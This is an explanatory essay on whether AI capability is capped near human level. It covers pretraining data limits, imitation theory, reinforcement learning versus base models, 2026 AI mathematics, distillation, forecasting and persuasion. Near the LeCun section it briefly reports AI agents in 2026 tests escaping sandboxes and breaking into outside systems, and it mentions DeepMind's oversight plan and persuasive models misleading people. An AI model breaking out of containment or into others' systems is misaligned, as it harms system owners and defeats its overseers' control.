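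The early part of the chart supports the 2024 reports. The blog post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), from Don't Worry About the Vase, notes that little changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years later. GPT-4.5 was an exception, a much larger model that scored about as well as the later GPT-5.5. So a bigger model could still lower the loss during the flat years, but OpenAI evidently didn't find the improvement worth the running costs.

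With GPT-5.3, the loss began to fall about seven times as fast as before, by Cotra and Denain's estimate. Their organisation, METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, called the acceleration very striking. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports in *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) that other reasonable ways of fitting the lines give ratios from four to ten.

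In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026), a machine-learning researcher and author, took the chart as confirmation that pretraining had never stopped working and had only become boring next to reinforcement learning. Raschka would have liked to see the same losses plotted against training compute. This matters for the argument about data because, without knowing how much compute and text went into each model, nobody outside OpenAI can say whether the recent fall in loss came from larger models, new data or better algorithms.

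The measurement is also in doubt. OpenAI admits that its sample of code is small, and Ord suspects that the shape of the curve is an artefact. Don't Worry About the Vase calls this unlikely but possible, and describes a specific problem with the flat stretch. Between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, OpenAI changed how it divides text into tokens. If the old method cuts a line of code into ten tokens and the new one cuts it into eight, the same total uncertainty gives a 25% higher average per token. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, the change may hide some real progress in 2024. It would not explain the steep fall in 2026, though, if the later models all divide text the same way.

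Another objection, made by gw (2026) in *gw's Shortform* on the forum LessWrong, accepts the numbers but argues that OpenAI had just been catching up. By this account, the company failed for two years to make larger pretraining runs work. When it fixed the problem, around March 2026, it could apply two years of accumulated research at once, then use chips it already had for a few larger runs in quick succession. The five or six months between the first of the new models and GPT-6.2 would fit this account, since outsiders usually estimate that the largest runs take three to four months. gw calls this the explanation to beat and faults METR for leaving it out.

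If gw is right, the loss should soon fall more slowly again. Pachocki expects otherwise. According to Lorica, he thinks a similar burst of improvements in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to the discoveries. Another year of figures should help settle the question.

Anthropic's data give some support to gw. After Kaplan published the company's loss curve in December 2026, METR found that Anthropic's loss had also fallen faster during the year, though less clearly than OpenAI's. Techkoll reports that one reason may be that Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. The two companies use different test material, so their loss levels are not comparable. But a shortage of human text would presumably have affected both companies, so a plateau at only one suggests a problem specific to that company.

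Strangely, the acceleration does not show up in what the models can do, since neither METR's capability index nor Epoch AI's has a matching break in early 2026. In a note, three METR researchers offer a hypothesis to explain this. Models differ in how much they gain from writing more tokens before they answer, and progress in that skill can raise test scores while pretraining loss barely changes. OpenAI's models may have relied more on this kind of progress at some times and more on progress in pretraining at others.

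The opposite had happened earlier. In mid-to-late 2024, when reasoning models arrived, capability at OpenAI started rising about twice as fast, as the pseudonymous AI writer nostalgebraist points out in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of notes begun that year. OpenAI's pretraining loss was almost flat at the time. When the loss later began to fall faster, capability growth did not speed up again. At Anthropic, a similar doubling came only in late 2025. Anyone using OpenAI's loss curve to predict when its capability would surge or stall would have been wrong both times.

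### Which parts of the claim held

The supply of human writing is finite, but whether developers will exhaust it around 2028 is still an open question. If the largest runs have only recently passed 10²⁶ FLOP, the Chinchilla formula implies that they need about 18 trillion tokens, or perhaps 40 trillion for a developer that trains on extra text to keep its models small. That is between a twentieth and a tenth of the effective stock. So when pretraining faltered in 2024, most of the usable text on the web had not yet been used for training, unless good text is much scarcer than Villalobos and colleagues estimated. Cost and engineering trouble look like better explanations for the slowdown than a shortage of text.

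Sutskever's narrower claim has held up fairly well. Making the same kind of model bigger was no longer worthwhile, at least at OpenAI, and the ideas he listed as successors drove the next two years of progress. But the end of pretraining "as we know it" turned out to be a pause at one company, after which the loss fell faster than before.

The claim was wrong because a limit on text did not turn out to be a limit on ability. Capability rose while OpenAI's model loss stayed flat, mainly because reinforcement learning uses problems with checkable answers, which developers can generate. For tasks whose answers no program can check, developers still depend heavily on human writing and judgement, so a shortage could slow them down. The leading developers stopped publishing the size of their training sets years ago, so the text could run out without anyone outside the companies noticing.

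## The claim that an imitator cannot surpass what it imitates

Pretraining rewards a model for giving a high probability to whatever a person wrote next, mistakes included. A model that did this perfectly would write as people do. The claim is that more data or computing power would therefore bring a model closer to human level but never past it.

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, proved a version of this. Suppose that k experts answer questions in equal shares, and a model trains on unlimited examples of their answers. To minimise its loss, the model must give each answer the average of the probabilities that the experts give it. If it then picks answers at random according to those probabilities, its expected score R is the average of the experts' scores:

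R(model) = (R₁ + R₂ + … + Rₖ)/k

An average can't exceed the largest number in it. If three doctors diagnose 50%, 60% and 70% of cases correctly, a perfect imitator of all three gets 60% right, which is worse than the best doctor.

Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who spent 12 years as Meta's chief AI scientist, makes a related case against language models. *A toddler beats ChatGPT* (Dina, 2026) reports his view that they handle strings of symbols well but will not lead to real intelligence, because a child learns more from watching the world than a chatbot learns from all the text online. In talks, LeCun has estimated that a four-year-old has been awake for about 16,000 hours and has taken in about two megabytes a second through the eyes, or 1.2 × 10¹⁴ bytes in total. A large 2024 training set of 15 trillion tokens contains about half as many bytes. But bytes are a poor measure of how much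 there is to learn, since one moment of vision looks much like the next, and people born blind grow up intelligent without any visual data.

LeCun has also argued that the small chance of error at each token compounds, so a long answer will almost certainly go wrong. That follows only if a model can never recover from a mistake, and current models often detect a mistake and backtrack.

LeCun claims a limit on language models, not on AI in general. His new company, AMI Labs, raised a reported $1 billion to build "world models", which are meant to understand physical surroundings as a child or an animal does.

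### Predicting a person and being one

In *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators*, the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky (2023) argues that predicting human text can require more than human ability. He imagines a web page that lists products of two primes, each followed by its two prime factors. The person who wrote the list only had to choose the primes and multiply them, but a model that reads from left to right sees the product first and has to factor it to predict the primes. This is trivial for 15, but no existing computer can do it for a product of 600 digits.

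Ordinary text can also be harder to predict than to write. A scientist can write up a result in minutes once the experiment is over, but a model given only the description of the method must predict what the experiment would find. Predicting a person's mistake requires knowledge of both the subject and the person, so a model that imitates someone convincingly may be more capable in the subject than they are.

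Yudkowsky called it "naked mathematical truth" that the training task is harder than being an actual human. Some of the comments on *GPTs are Predictors, not Imitators* dispute this step. The best possible score on a task says little about how close a particular model will get to it, and being a human is also a task at which one could always do better. A narrower claim survives these objections, which is that training never stops rewarding improvement when a model reaches human level. That removes one reason to expect a stop there, but it doesn't show that a model can get further. (In some tasks even perfect skill would gain little over a good human, but that limit would come from the task and not from imitation.)

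*Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species* adds that people also predict what their senses will register next. If so, we cannot judge how capable something is just from knowing that it is a predictor.

A model that could do better than the people in its data may still reproduce their mistakes, because training rewarded it for doing so. Its developer needs a way to bring out the better answers.

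### How pooling removes errors

One way an imitator can surpass the experts it imitates is to take their majority vote. Suppose three experts each answer a yes-or-no question correctly 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. All three are right with probability 0.6³, or 21.6%. Exactly two are right with probability 3 × 0.6² × 0.4, or 43.2%. The majority is therefore right 64.8% of the time, more often than any single expert. With 101 such experts, the majority is right about 98% of the time.

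The gain disappears if the experts learned the same error from the same textbook. If each expert is right only 40% of the time, taking the majority answer of three lowers accuracy to 35.2%.

A language model can carry out this vote without extra training. A setting called temperature controls how it chooses among possible answers. At a temperature of 1, the case the proof covers, it picks each answer with the probability it assigns to that answer. Near zero, it always picks the most probable answer, which amounts to a majority vote of the people in the training data.

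Zhang and colleagues tested this with chess. They trained three small models on text records of games from the website Lichess, without giving them the rules or showing them a board. The first model's training data included only games by players rated up to 1000, the second's up to 1300 and the third's up to 1500. At a temperature near zero, the first two models played at a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their data. The improvement came mostly from a few positions, presumably those where an individual player might blunder but most players would not.

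The third model did not play better than the players in its training data. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a player rated 1000 resembles one rated 1500 who makes many random mistakes, but that a player rated 1500 does not resemble an error-prone player rated 2000. In the positions they could compare, the stronger players' moves also varied less, so there was less to gain from a vote. They stress that their result concerns the removal of errors and is not evidence that a model can find solutions that no human expert could.

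Pooling therefore refutes the claim that an imitator can never beat the best of those it imitates, but the gains from pooling are also limited. The chess program AlphaZero went much further by learning from games against itself, and far surpassed the best earlier programs. It used reinforcement learning, so an important question is whether reinforcement learning can do the same for language models.

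### Whether reinforcement learning goes beyond the base model

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, concluded that the reinforcement learning methods of the time could not give a model reasoning capacity beyond that of its base model, the version before reinforcement learning. They compared the two versions using pass@k, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in k attempts.

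An invented example shows why k matters. A base model solves each of two problems, A and B, in 2% of its attempts. Its pass@1 is 2%, but its pass@256 is 1 − 0.98²⁵⁶, or 99.4%. After reinforcement learning, it solves A 90% of the time and B never. Its pass@1 has risen to 45%, which makes it far more useful, but its pass@256 has fallen to 50% because it can no longer solve B.

In mathematics, programming and problems with images, Yue and colleagues found that the trained models did better at small k, but the base models overtook them when k reached the tens or hundreds. On one mathematics test, a base model with 32 billion parameters scored about nine percentage points higher than its trained version at k = 128. The base models could solve nearly all the problems that the trained models could. A small distilled model, by contrast, did better than its base model at every k.

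The way these models are trained explains much of this. A common method samples a group of attempts at each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. If every attempt fails, all the scores equal the average and the model learns nothing from that problem. A model that succeeds once in 10,000 attempts has a 0.08% chance of producing a success in a group of eight. Zhou (2026), in *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary*, argues that such rare solutions can vanish during training because they are sampled too rarely to be reinforced.

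Critics first questioned the measure. Answers in the American contest AIME, which Yue and colleagues used, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so random guessing would have a 64% chance of producing the right answer at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, counted an attempt only if its reasoning was also correct. On that measure, the trained model beat its base model at every k up to 1,024. However, another AI model judged the reasoning, with only some checks by hand. Yue and colleagues had themselves checked solutions to some of the hardest problems and found that the base model usually had at least one sound solution. Guessing also can't explain their programming results, because a program has to pass a set of tests.

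Other researchers changed the training. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026) looked for problems at the edge of what a model could solve in 256 attempts. They showed it a stronger model's solutions to about 20 of them, then continued with reinforcement learning. After three rounds, pass@256 was on average 9.8 points above the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning had lowered it by half a point. This is partly a result about distillation, because the method relies on a stronger teacher, which the developer of the world's best model would not have. But *Beyond Pass@1* (2025) reports gains in pass@k up to k = 1,024 from a method in which the model itself writes new variations of its training problems.

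The evidence also conflicts on whether a model can learn to combine skills it already has. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (2025), a small model learned to solve number puzzles using arithmetic patterns that the researchers had removed from its training. The base model almost never used those patterns where they were needed, even with 512 times as many attempts. By contrast, *Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning could take a model from two-part problems to chains of three to five parts, but achieved nothing if the model had never seen a two-part example. *OMEGA* (2025) found that success stayed near zero in most settings where a problem required a new strategy.

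Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, offers a way to reconcile these results. Qu argues that the outcome depends on whether the base model has the component skills and whether it ever produces a complete solution that training can reinforce. In Qu's experiments with three small models, some had every component skill but learned nothing because they never combined them. After a modest number of worked examples, the same kind of training led to large gains.

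The evidence so far favors Yue and colleagues on ordinary reinforcement learning. In *What Outcome RL Buys*, Yang (2026) examined 20 published models and measured how much of each one's score came from problems that its starting model had failed in all eight attempts. After subtracting the reverse cases, this was at most 2.1 percentage points. Most of the improvement came from finishing within the length limit or from being right more reliably. *Ring-Zero* (2026), which describes reinforcement learning on a trillion-parameter model, also concludes that the method cannot invent concepts or proof techniques that pretraining did not supply.

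But the boundary in this dispute is the limit of the base model's abilities, not of humanity's. If a base model finds a valid proof of an unsolved problem once in 100,000 attempts, and a program can recognise the proof, the developer can stay within that boundary and still obtain a result that no human has achieved. Reinforcement learning makes such successes more common, and the developer can move the boundary by adding them to the next model's pretraining data. A safety tester who gives a base model only one attempt at each dangerous task may miss rare successes and so badly underestimate what further training would bring out.

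### The mathematics of 2026

In 2026, AI solved problems that no human had solved. On 8 September, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow, can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force. *"Why would you ruin your career?"* (Live Science, 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. In November, AI helped prove the Riemann hypothesis. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems in mathematics as solved within six months, more than were solved from 1992 to 2025.

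The originality of this work is open to question. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its Navier–Stokes method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, though OpenAI denies having seen that work. Matrix multiplication is a clearer example of originality. The number of operations needed to multiply two large n-by-n tables of numbers grows as n raised to some power. Decades of human work had lowered the proven upper limit on that power from 3 to about 2.37, and many researchers expected the true value to be 2. In *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026), Maier describes an AI-generated proof that puts it at exactly 2.25. A model that merely pooled expert opinion would probably have answered 2.

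These results refute the claim that AI trained on human text must stop at human level. They don't refute the theorem about averages, because it covers a kind of system that leading developers no longer build. The systems that found the proofs also used reinforcement learning, long computation and, in many cases, a program that checked their work.

LeCun now allows exceptions to this claim. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reports that he told an audience in Seoul in October that current AI only reproduces accumulated human knowledge, except in mathematics and software development. The exception fits the evidence well, since a program can often check the answer in both fields. But it matters a lot for safety, because writing software and breaking into it require much the same skills.

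### From limited models to open release

While LeCun worked at Meta, it was the most prominent company to publish its models' parameters for anyone to download and modify. Meta defended this partly by arguing from imitation. Zuckerberg (2024), in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, argued that because models learn from information already on the internet, anyone assessing their dangers should ask whether they help more than a search engine does. LeCun had told the *Financial Times* in 2023 that debate about existential risk was premature until someone had a design that could learn as well as a cat.

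Meta also had business reasons for open release. Zuckerberg said the company did not make its money by selling access to models and did not want to depend on a competitor's. The belief that models were limited was probably more an answer to an objection to open release than a motive for it.

Zuckerberg's question about search engines was a good one for the models of 2024, but its answer can change as models improve. Nobody can recall a published model, and other people can train it further. If the base model contains rare solutions that reinforcement learning can make reliable, tests at release will not show everything its users will eventually get from it.

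In July 2025, Zuckerberg wrote in a letter titled *Personal Superintelligence* that superintelligence was now in sight and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released openly. Meta had become less committed to openness as its estimate of what AI could become rose, though competition may have mattered as much as safety. That November, LeCun told Zuckerberg he was leaving.

LeCun has not followed Meta. *Yann LeCun, ex-directeur scientifique de l'IA chez Meta, dit n'avoir aucune crainte* contrasts his support for open source with the strict regulation favoured by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. In Seoul he opposed calls to slow AI development, arguing that current AI is not smart enough to control humanity and that progress will be gradual. *‘I think he’s completely deluded’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when AI agents broke into outside computer systems during tests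 in 2026, he blamed leaky sandboxes, the sealed-off environments meant to contain them. A leak explains how the agents got out, but not how they were able to break into other systems, which they did with much less ability than controlling humanity would take.

### From "no human ceiling" to AI overseers

Google DeepMind, Google's main AI laboratory, took the opposite view in its safety plan, *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025). The plan lists "no human ceiling" first among its assumptions. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle that would keep AI at human level under current methods, so they treat greater ability as a serious possibility to prepare for. They note that even human-level skill would produce results beyond human reach if many copies of a system ran at high speed. They also cite AlphaFold, a DeepMind system that predicts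 protein structures far better than any person can.

The plan therefore calls for a different kind of supervision. A person can judge the work of a less capable system by looking at it. As the system becomes more capable than the person, they may no longer be able to tell a good answer from a convincing bad one, and the volume of work makes this harder. The plan therefore relies on AI to help with the checking, an approach it calls amplified oversight. Because these checks will take a lot of resources, a monitor that needs fewer would look at everything first and pass on only the most suspicious cases.

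Mathematics has already run into a mild form of this problem. Retraction Watch (2026), in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, reports that OpenAI posted the 722 AI-written papers at once in October, then found a sign error affecting three of them. According to the Xena Project's *and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), about 45% of the papers came with proofs that a computer could check. Someone has to read the others. Most work outside mathematics has no such checker, so the plan depends on AI overseers that may share the faults they are looking for.

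The plan needs only the modest assumption that nobody has found an obstacle. Shah and colleagues also considered what would happen if they were wrong. If progress stalled, much of their research would lose its relevance, but so would the dangers it addressed, and they describe this as failing "relatively gracefully". If a new kind of AI replaced the current one, as LeCun hopes, many of their plans would no longer be appropriate. The plan is meant for AI that matches or exceeds 99% of skilled adults across a wide range of non-physical tasks, and it leaves the novel risks of superintelligence to later work.

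### Distillation and the Chinese laboratories

The same question arises in distillation, where a model imitates another model instead of a human expert. A student model that copies its teacher's answers exactly, including the errors, will at best equal the teacher.

But a student model has to stay behind its teacher only if it does nothing except copy, and a developer can filter out the teacher's errors. Suppose a teacher solves each problem 60% of the time, and the developer asks for four attempts at each and keeps only the answers that pass an automatic check. The student can then learn from correct answers to 1 − 0.4⁴, or 97.4%, of the problems. The developer can also combine several teachers, or continue with reinforcement learning. Many of the models in Yang's study began as distilled models and became more reliable through reinforcement learning.

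On 8 September 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, 2026). *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (Reuters, 2026) quotes an unnamed American official as saying that Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with the Chinese developers told Reuters that it was one factor among several. Chinese officials reportedly defended distillation in July as a standard technique. It is one, but OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

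If the American official is right, blocking distillation would do a great deal to preserve the American lead. That view depends on a limit claim, that Chinese laboratories could not keep up without American models to copy. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which improved without a teacher's examples, is some evidence against this claim. A company that loses access to American models may still reach the same level later and at greater cost, which would make the lack of a teacher a bottleneck rather than a hard limit. American companies could find out which it is by blocking the accounts that Chinese developers use. If copying is the main reason for China's progress, the gap should widen over the next few model releases.

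## The claim that some tasks leave little room above human ability

A limit can also come from the task. No amount of skill lets anyone call a fair coin toss correctly more than half the time in the long run. Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor believe that some much more important tasks are partly like this. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they named forecasting and persuasion, and predicted that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people at either.

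### Irreducible error

Forecasters often grade themselves with the Brier score. For each question they take the probability they gave, subtract 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and square the result. They then average over all the questions, and lower is better. If an event really has a probability q, and a forecaster gives it a probability p, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)²

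The first term is irreducible error, which remains even for a perfect forecaster. It is 0.25 for a fair coin and 0.21 for an event with a 70% chance. The second term is the forecaster's own error, which skill can reduce to zero. A forecaster who wrongly puts the 70% event at 60% adds only 0.01, for an expected score of 0.22, so a perfect forecaster would score only slightly better.

Narayanan and Kapoor claimed that forecasting and persuasion have high irreducible error, and that people are already close to that limit. They contrasted these tasks with chess, where people lose to machines because they calculate slowly. They thought that few real tasks put people at such a disadvantage. They also proposed a demanding comparison for AI. It would compete against trained people, preferably working in teams and with simple automated tools, at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections and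 at persuading people to act against their own interests. They admitted that they did not know how much allowance to make for minor human failings such as impatience.

This is hard to test because nobody can observe q. A forecaster's record gives only the total of the two terms, so a score of 0.08 could be nearly perfect or leave plenty of room for improvement. The value of q also depends on what the forecaster can find out. Someone who could measure a coin's speed and spin as it left the hand might predict how it would land. An election may be a toss-up to a person with a week to research it but not to a system that can read every local newspaper overnight.

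### From the prediction to policy

Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI will be far easier to control if it is not much more capable than people who use AI, especially if it cannot persuade people to act against their interests. Ordinary engineering methods would then help a great deal. Operators could audit systems, restrict their access to other computers and shut them down automatically when something went wrong.

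They therefore opposed drastic measures meant to guard against an uncontrollable superintelligence, such as requiring licences to build powerful models or banning their open release. If AI turned out to be a normal technology, these measures would leave it in the hands of a few companies, and a flaw in one widely used model could affect everything built on it.

Narayanan and Kapoor preferred resilience, or preparing society to absorb shocks and limit the damage. For example, a model asked to write a persuasive email lacks the information to distinguish marketing from fraud, so the better defences are email filters, browsers that block malicious sites and staff training, which also work against human fraudsters. They also wanted governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in itself, by funding research into how attackers actually use AI and requiring companies to report incidents.

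Most of these policies make sense however AI develops. The exceptions include open release of models, which Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledged could make a superintelligence harder to control. They still recommended it, cautiously, and told policymakers to be ready to change course.

This argument depends partly on the claim about limits and partly on how quickly AI can affect the world. AI does good or harm when people deploy it, and organisations take a long time to change. Factories, for example, needed about 40 years to get much out of electricity. *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, 2025) adds that many of the limits on AI's power, mostly bottlenecks, lie outside the system, so it cannot remove them by improving its own design.

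Their hard limit applied only to certain tasks. They accepted that AI's capabilities would probably increase indefinitely, and declined to guess what would come after the world they described.

### Forecasting tournaments

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, people with outstanding forecasting records. Some of its questions come from data series such as share prices and economic statistics. Others come from prediction markets and similar platforms, and more often concern one-off events. In the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?*, the best model had a Brier score of 0.101, behind the superforecasters' 0.081. Models were improving by about 0.016 a year, so the institute expected them to catch up in late 2026.

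They did so slightly early. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters. The top system, from Cassi AI, breaks each question into smaller ones, searches for recent news and combines the forecasts of several models. It was the first named system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast on the market questions.

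Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected in *Not So Fast* that the human scores came from a single exercise in 2024. The AI systems had answered different questions, so the institute had to adjust for difficulty to compare the two. The institute concedes that this adjustment becomes less reliable over time. In Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*, one superforecaster added that if enough systems are tested every two weeks, one will eventually pass by luck.

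The forecasting website Metaculus avoids the first problem by giving people and AI bots the same questions at the same time. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports its results since 2024. In four tournaments from the third quarter of 2024 to the second quarter of 2025, a team of the best bots trailed a team of professional forecasters by 8.9 to 20 points per question. The bots trailed by 1.25 points in spring 2026 and by 0.26 in summer. If the two sides were equally good, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the summer one about 94% of the time.

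That doesn't prove they were equal. Metaculus's 95% confidence interval for the spring tournament ran from the bots trailing by 4.87 points to the bots leading by 2.37. In the summer, four of the ten professionals individually beat every bot. Most bots are also much weaker than the leading ones, and a team of all 274 trailed by about 12 points.

Results were similar in the Metaculus Cup, an open competition with about 50 questions a season. People took the top two places in spring 2026 and a bot came third. De Neufville (2026) reports in *Tetlock Among the Machines* that on 20 August a bot was leading the summer cup and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville, a forecaster, works with Preseen, the company behind the bot that came third in spring. A year earlier, he had written that language models couldn't compete with the best people on social and political questions.

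*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a critical response to Narayanan and Kapoor, lists their predictions about forecasting and persuasion among those that had already proved false or soon would. That is premature for forecasting, where AI has caught up with trained people but has not clearly overtaken them. This is consistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction, but also with a steadily improving system that is passing human level.

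### How much room is left

Results from the next year or two should help distinguish between these explanations. If the best systems drew level with superforecasters at 0.081 and kept improving by 0.016 a year, they would score about 0.065 a year later, a difference that tournaments ought to detect. In Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander called Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction a great test case, and said he had thought about it for longer than any of their others without finding a decisive refutation. He expected to have a good idea of the answer within a year.

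However, a bot that relies heavily on human forecasts and human writing could level off at human level because of how it learns, rather than because the task leaves little room above it. A plateau would be much stronger evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor's claim if bots that worked in very different ways all stopped at the same score.

The best argument that little room remains comes from a 2010 study of sports results and box office revenue, which Daniel Reeves co-wrote. It found that prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% to 6%. In Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, Alexander replied that sport is a poor guide because leagues try hard to make matches even. In the sports data, the market's Brier score was only 0.04 better than that of always guessing 50%. On Metaculus, where most questions concern geopolitics, professional forecasters beat guessing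 by 0.13, so those outcomes were evidently more predictable.

Alexander then tried to estimate how much better an ideal forecaster could do. If a market full of very good forecasters gave an event a 50% chance and the event later happened, he reckoned that the ideal forecaster would on average have given it between 54% and 62%. The lower figure assumes that AI improves on people by as much as markets improved on simple models, and the higher one is based on the gap between people and the best chess programs. He describes the arithmetic as partly guesswork. Both estimates assume that forecasting resembles some other case, so they can't show where the limit is, but they do illustrate what a modest advantage would look like.

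### Persuasion

Persuasion is harder to test, because an experimenter can't ethically try to talk people into ruining themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor complained that existing tests required too little of the people being persuaded. In one set of experiments, some participants only had to say whether they believed a claim, and others were asked to give a £20 bonus to charity, which many people would do without much persuading.

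The largest experiments also have the weakness that participants lose nothing by changing their opinions. Hackenburg and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people. Training a model specifically to persuade increased its effect by up to 51%, and better instructions increased it by up to 27%. These gains suggest that developers had not yet reached a ceiling on changing opinions, although the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

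A smaller experiment came closer to the prediction. In *Large Language Models Are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Human Persuaders*, Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) paid people to answer quiz questions correctly while a model or another person pushed them towards a particular answer. The human persuaders also earned money for succeeding. The model was more successful, even when arguing for wrong answers, and the people it misled earned less.

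These people acted against their interests, but only by small amounts and without knowing it. The human persuaders were ordinary participants, whereas Narayanan and Kapoor had specified trained ones, who might have done better. The result is still evidence against the idea that people in general are close to the limit of persuasion, but it leaves the prediction about experts and serious sacrifices largely untested.

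### Small advantages, repeated

Even if AI can only ever be slightly better than people, that may be enough. Someone who wins 54% of even-money bets will often lose on a given day, but has about a 99% chance of finishing ahead over 1,000 bets of equal size. A person may need several hours to find and research each bet, while AI can place bets in hundreds of markets a week.

One founder told Alexander that his AI had turned $35 into $2 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. If true, this shows how quickly a modest advantage can compound. But the founder did not expect to repeat it, because his AI had taken most of the easy money and competitors with similar systems had arrived, shrinking his advantage.

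Speed also changes who can use a skill. Alexander spent five minutes and $8 to get a forecast of the chance that the number of colds will be halved by 2040. He estimates that a team of human superforecasters would take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars. Similarly, a fraudster could use a model no more persuasive than a good salesman to run a million conversations at once.

Narayanan and Kapoor's closest reply is that speed doesn't matter in most kinds of work. Where it does, as in running a nuclear reactor, people build narrow automated tools for the fast parts and keep control of the whole. They also argue that defenders can use AI, often more effectively than attackers, because defenders can search their own systems for weaknesses first. This answer is reasonable for software but weaker for persuasion, since a bank can install a better filter, but its customers still have to judge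 for themselves whether to believe a caller.

The reply also assumes that people add something when they work with AI. In chess, as Narayanan and Kapoor note, a person can hardly do better than defer to the machine. De Neufville already asks how much human supervision AI forecasters still need. If they need very little, "people using AI" will no longer be a separate standard for measuring AI.

### The position in November 2026

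In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced a research organisation, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab. They expect AI capabilities to keep improving quickly and take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research. They call AI transformative, as Narayanan and Kapoor did in 2025 when they compared it with electricity.

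Kapoor and colleagues place themselves between two groups. One expects superintelligence to remove every obstacle, a belief they attribute to many AI company heads and to some of the industry's fiercest critics. The other treats existing institutions as fixed and wants technology to fit around them. In medicine, for example, the first group predicts rapid cures for nearly all diseases, and the second answers that clinical trials take years. Kapoor and colleagues agree that trials take years but want to know whether regulators could make them faster without making them less safe.

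The main change since 2025 is in the argument for the policy. Kapoor and colleagues now base it on the slowness of human and organisational change, which they think will hold back AI's effects more than any lack of capability. None of their four theses depends on people being near the limit of what is possible at any task. They also give more prominence to resilience, which they call the most neglected defence against AI's risks.

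This makes Narayanan and Kapoor's position less dependent on the results of the next forecasting tournament. If bots pull clearly ahead of the professionals in 2027, email filters and incident reports will be just as useful. But open release would be harder to defend, because they recommended it on the understanding that policymakers would reconsider if AI stopped behaving like a normal technology. They did not say what result would justify reconsidering.

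## Physical limits on computation

Every AI system runs on machines that use energy, take up space and send signals no faster than light. Physics therefore limits what any of them can compute, whatever the training method or the task. But people who say that AI is close to its "physical limits" often mean the limits of current chips, power grids or budgets, which engineers and investors can raise, unlike limits set by laws of nature. Most of the constraints that could restrict AI before 2030 come from engineering and money.

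### The energy cost of erasing a bit

The best-known limit that a law of nature sets on computing is Landauer's bound, which the physicist Rolf Landauer derived in 1961. A computer erases a bit when nothing in its later state reveals whether that bit was 0 or 1. Each erasure must release heat of at least

E = kT ln 2

Here k is Boltzmann's constant (1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin), T is the temperature in kelvins, and ln 2 is about 0.693. At room temperature, about 300 kelvins, the bound is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules.

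Real chips use far more energy per operation than Landauer's bound. According to Epoch AI's August 2024 study *Can AI Scaling Continue Through 2030?*, Nvidia's H100, then the leading AI chip, draws 700 watts and performs up to 2 × 10¹⁵ operations a second on 8-bit numbers. At that rate, each operation takes 3.5 × 10⁻¹³ joules, about 120 million times the bound.

That comparison is loose because the bound applies to erasing one bit, and an operation erases many. A chip that multiplies two 8-bit numbers and keeps an 8-bit answer turns 16 bits into 8, so it erases at least 8. Forethought's *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (2025) allows for 10 erasures per operation and concludes that chips could become about three million times as efficient as the best chips of early 2025.

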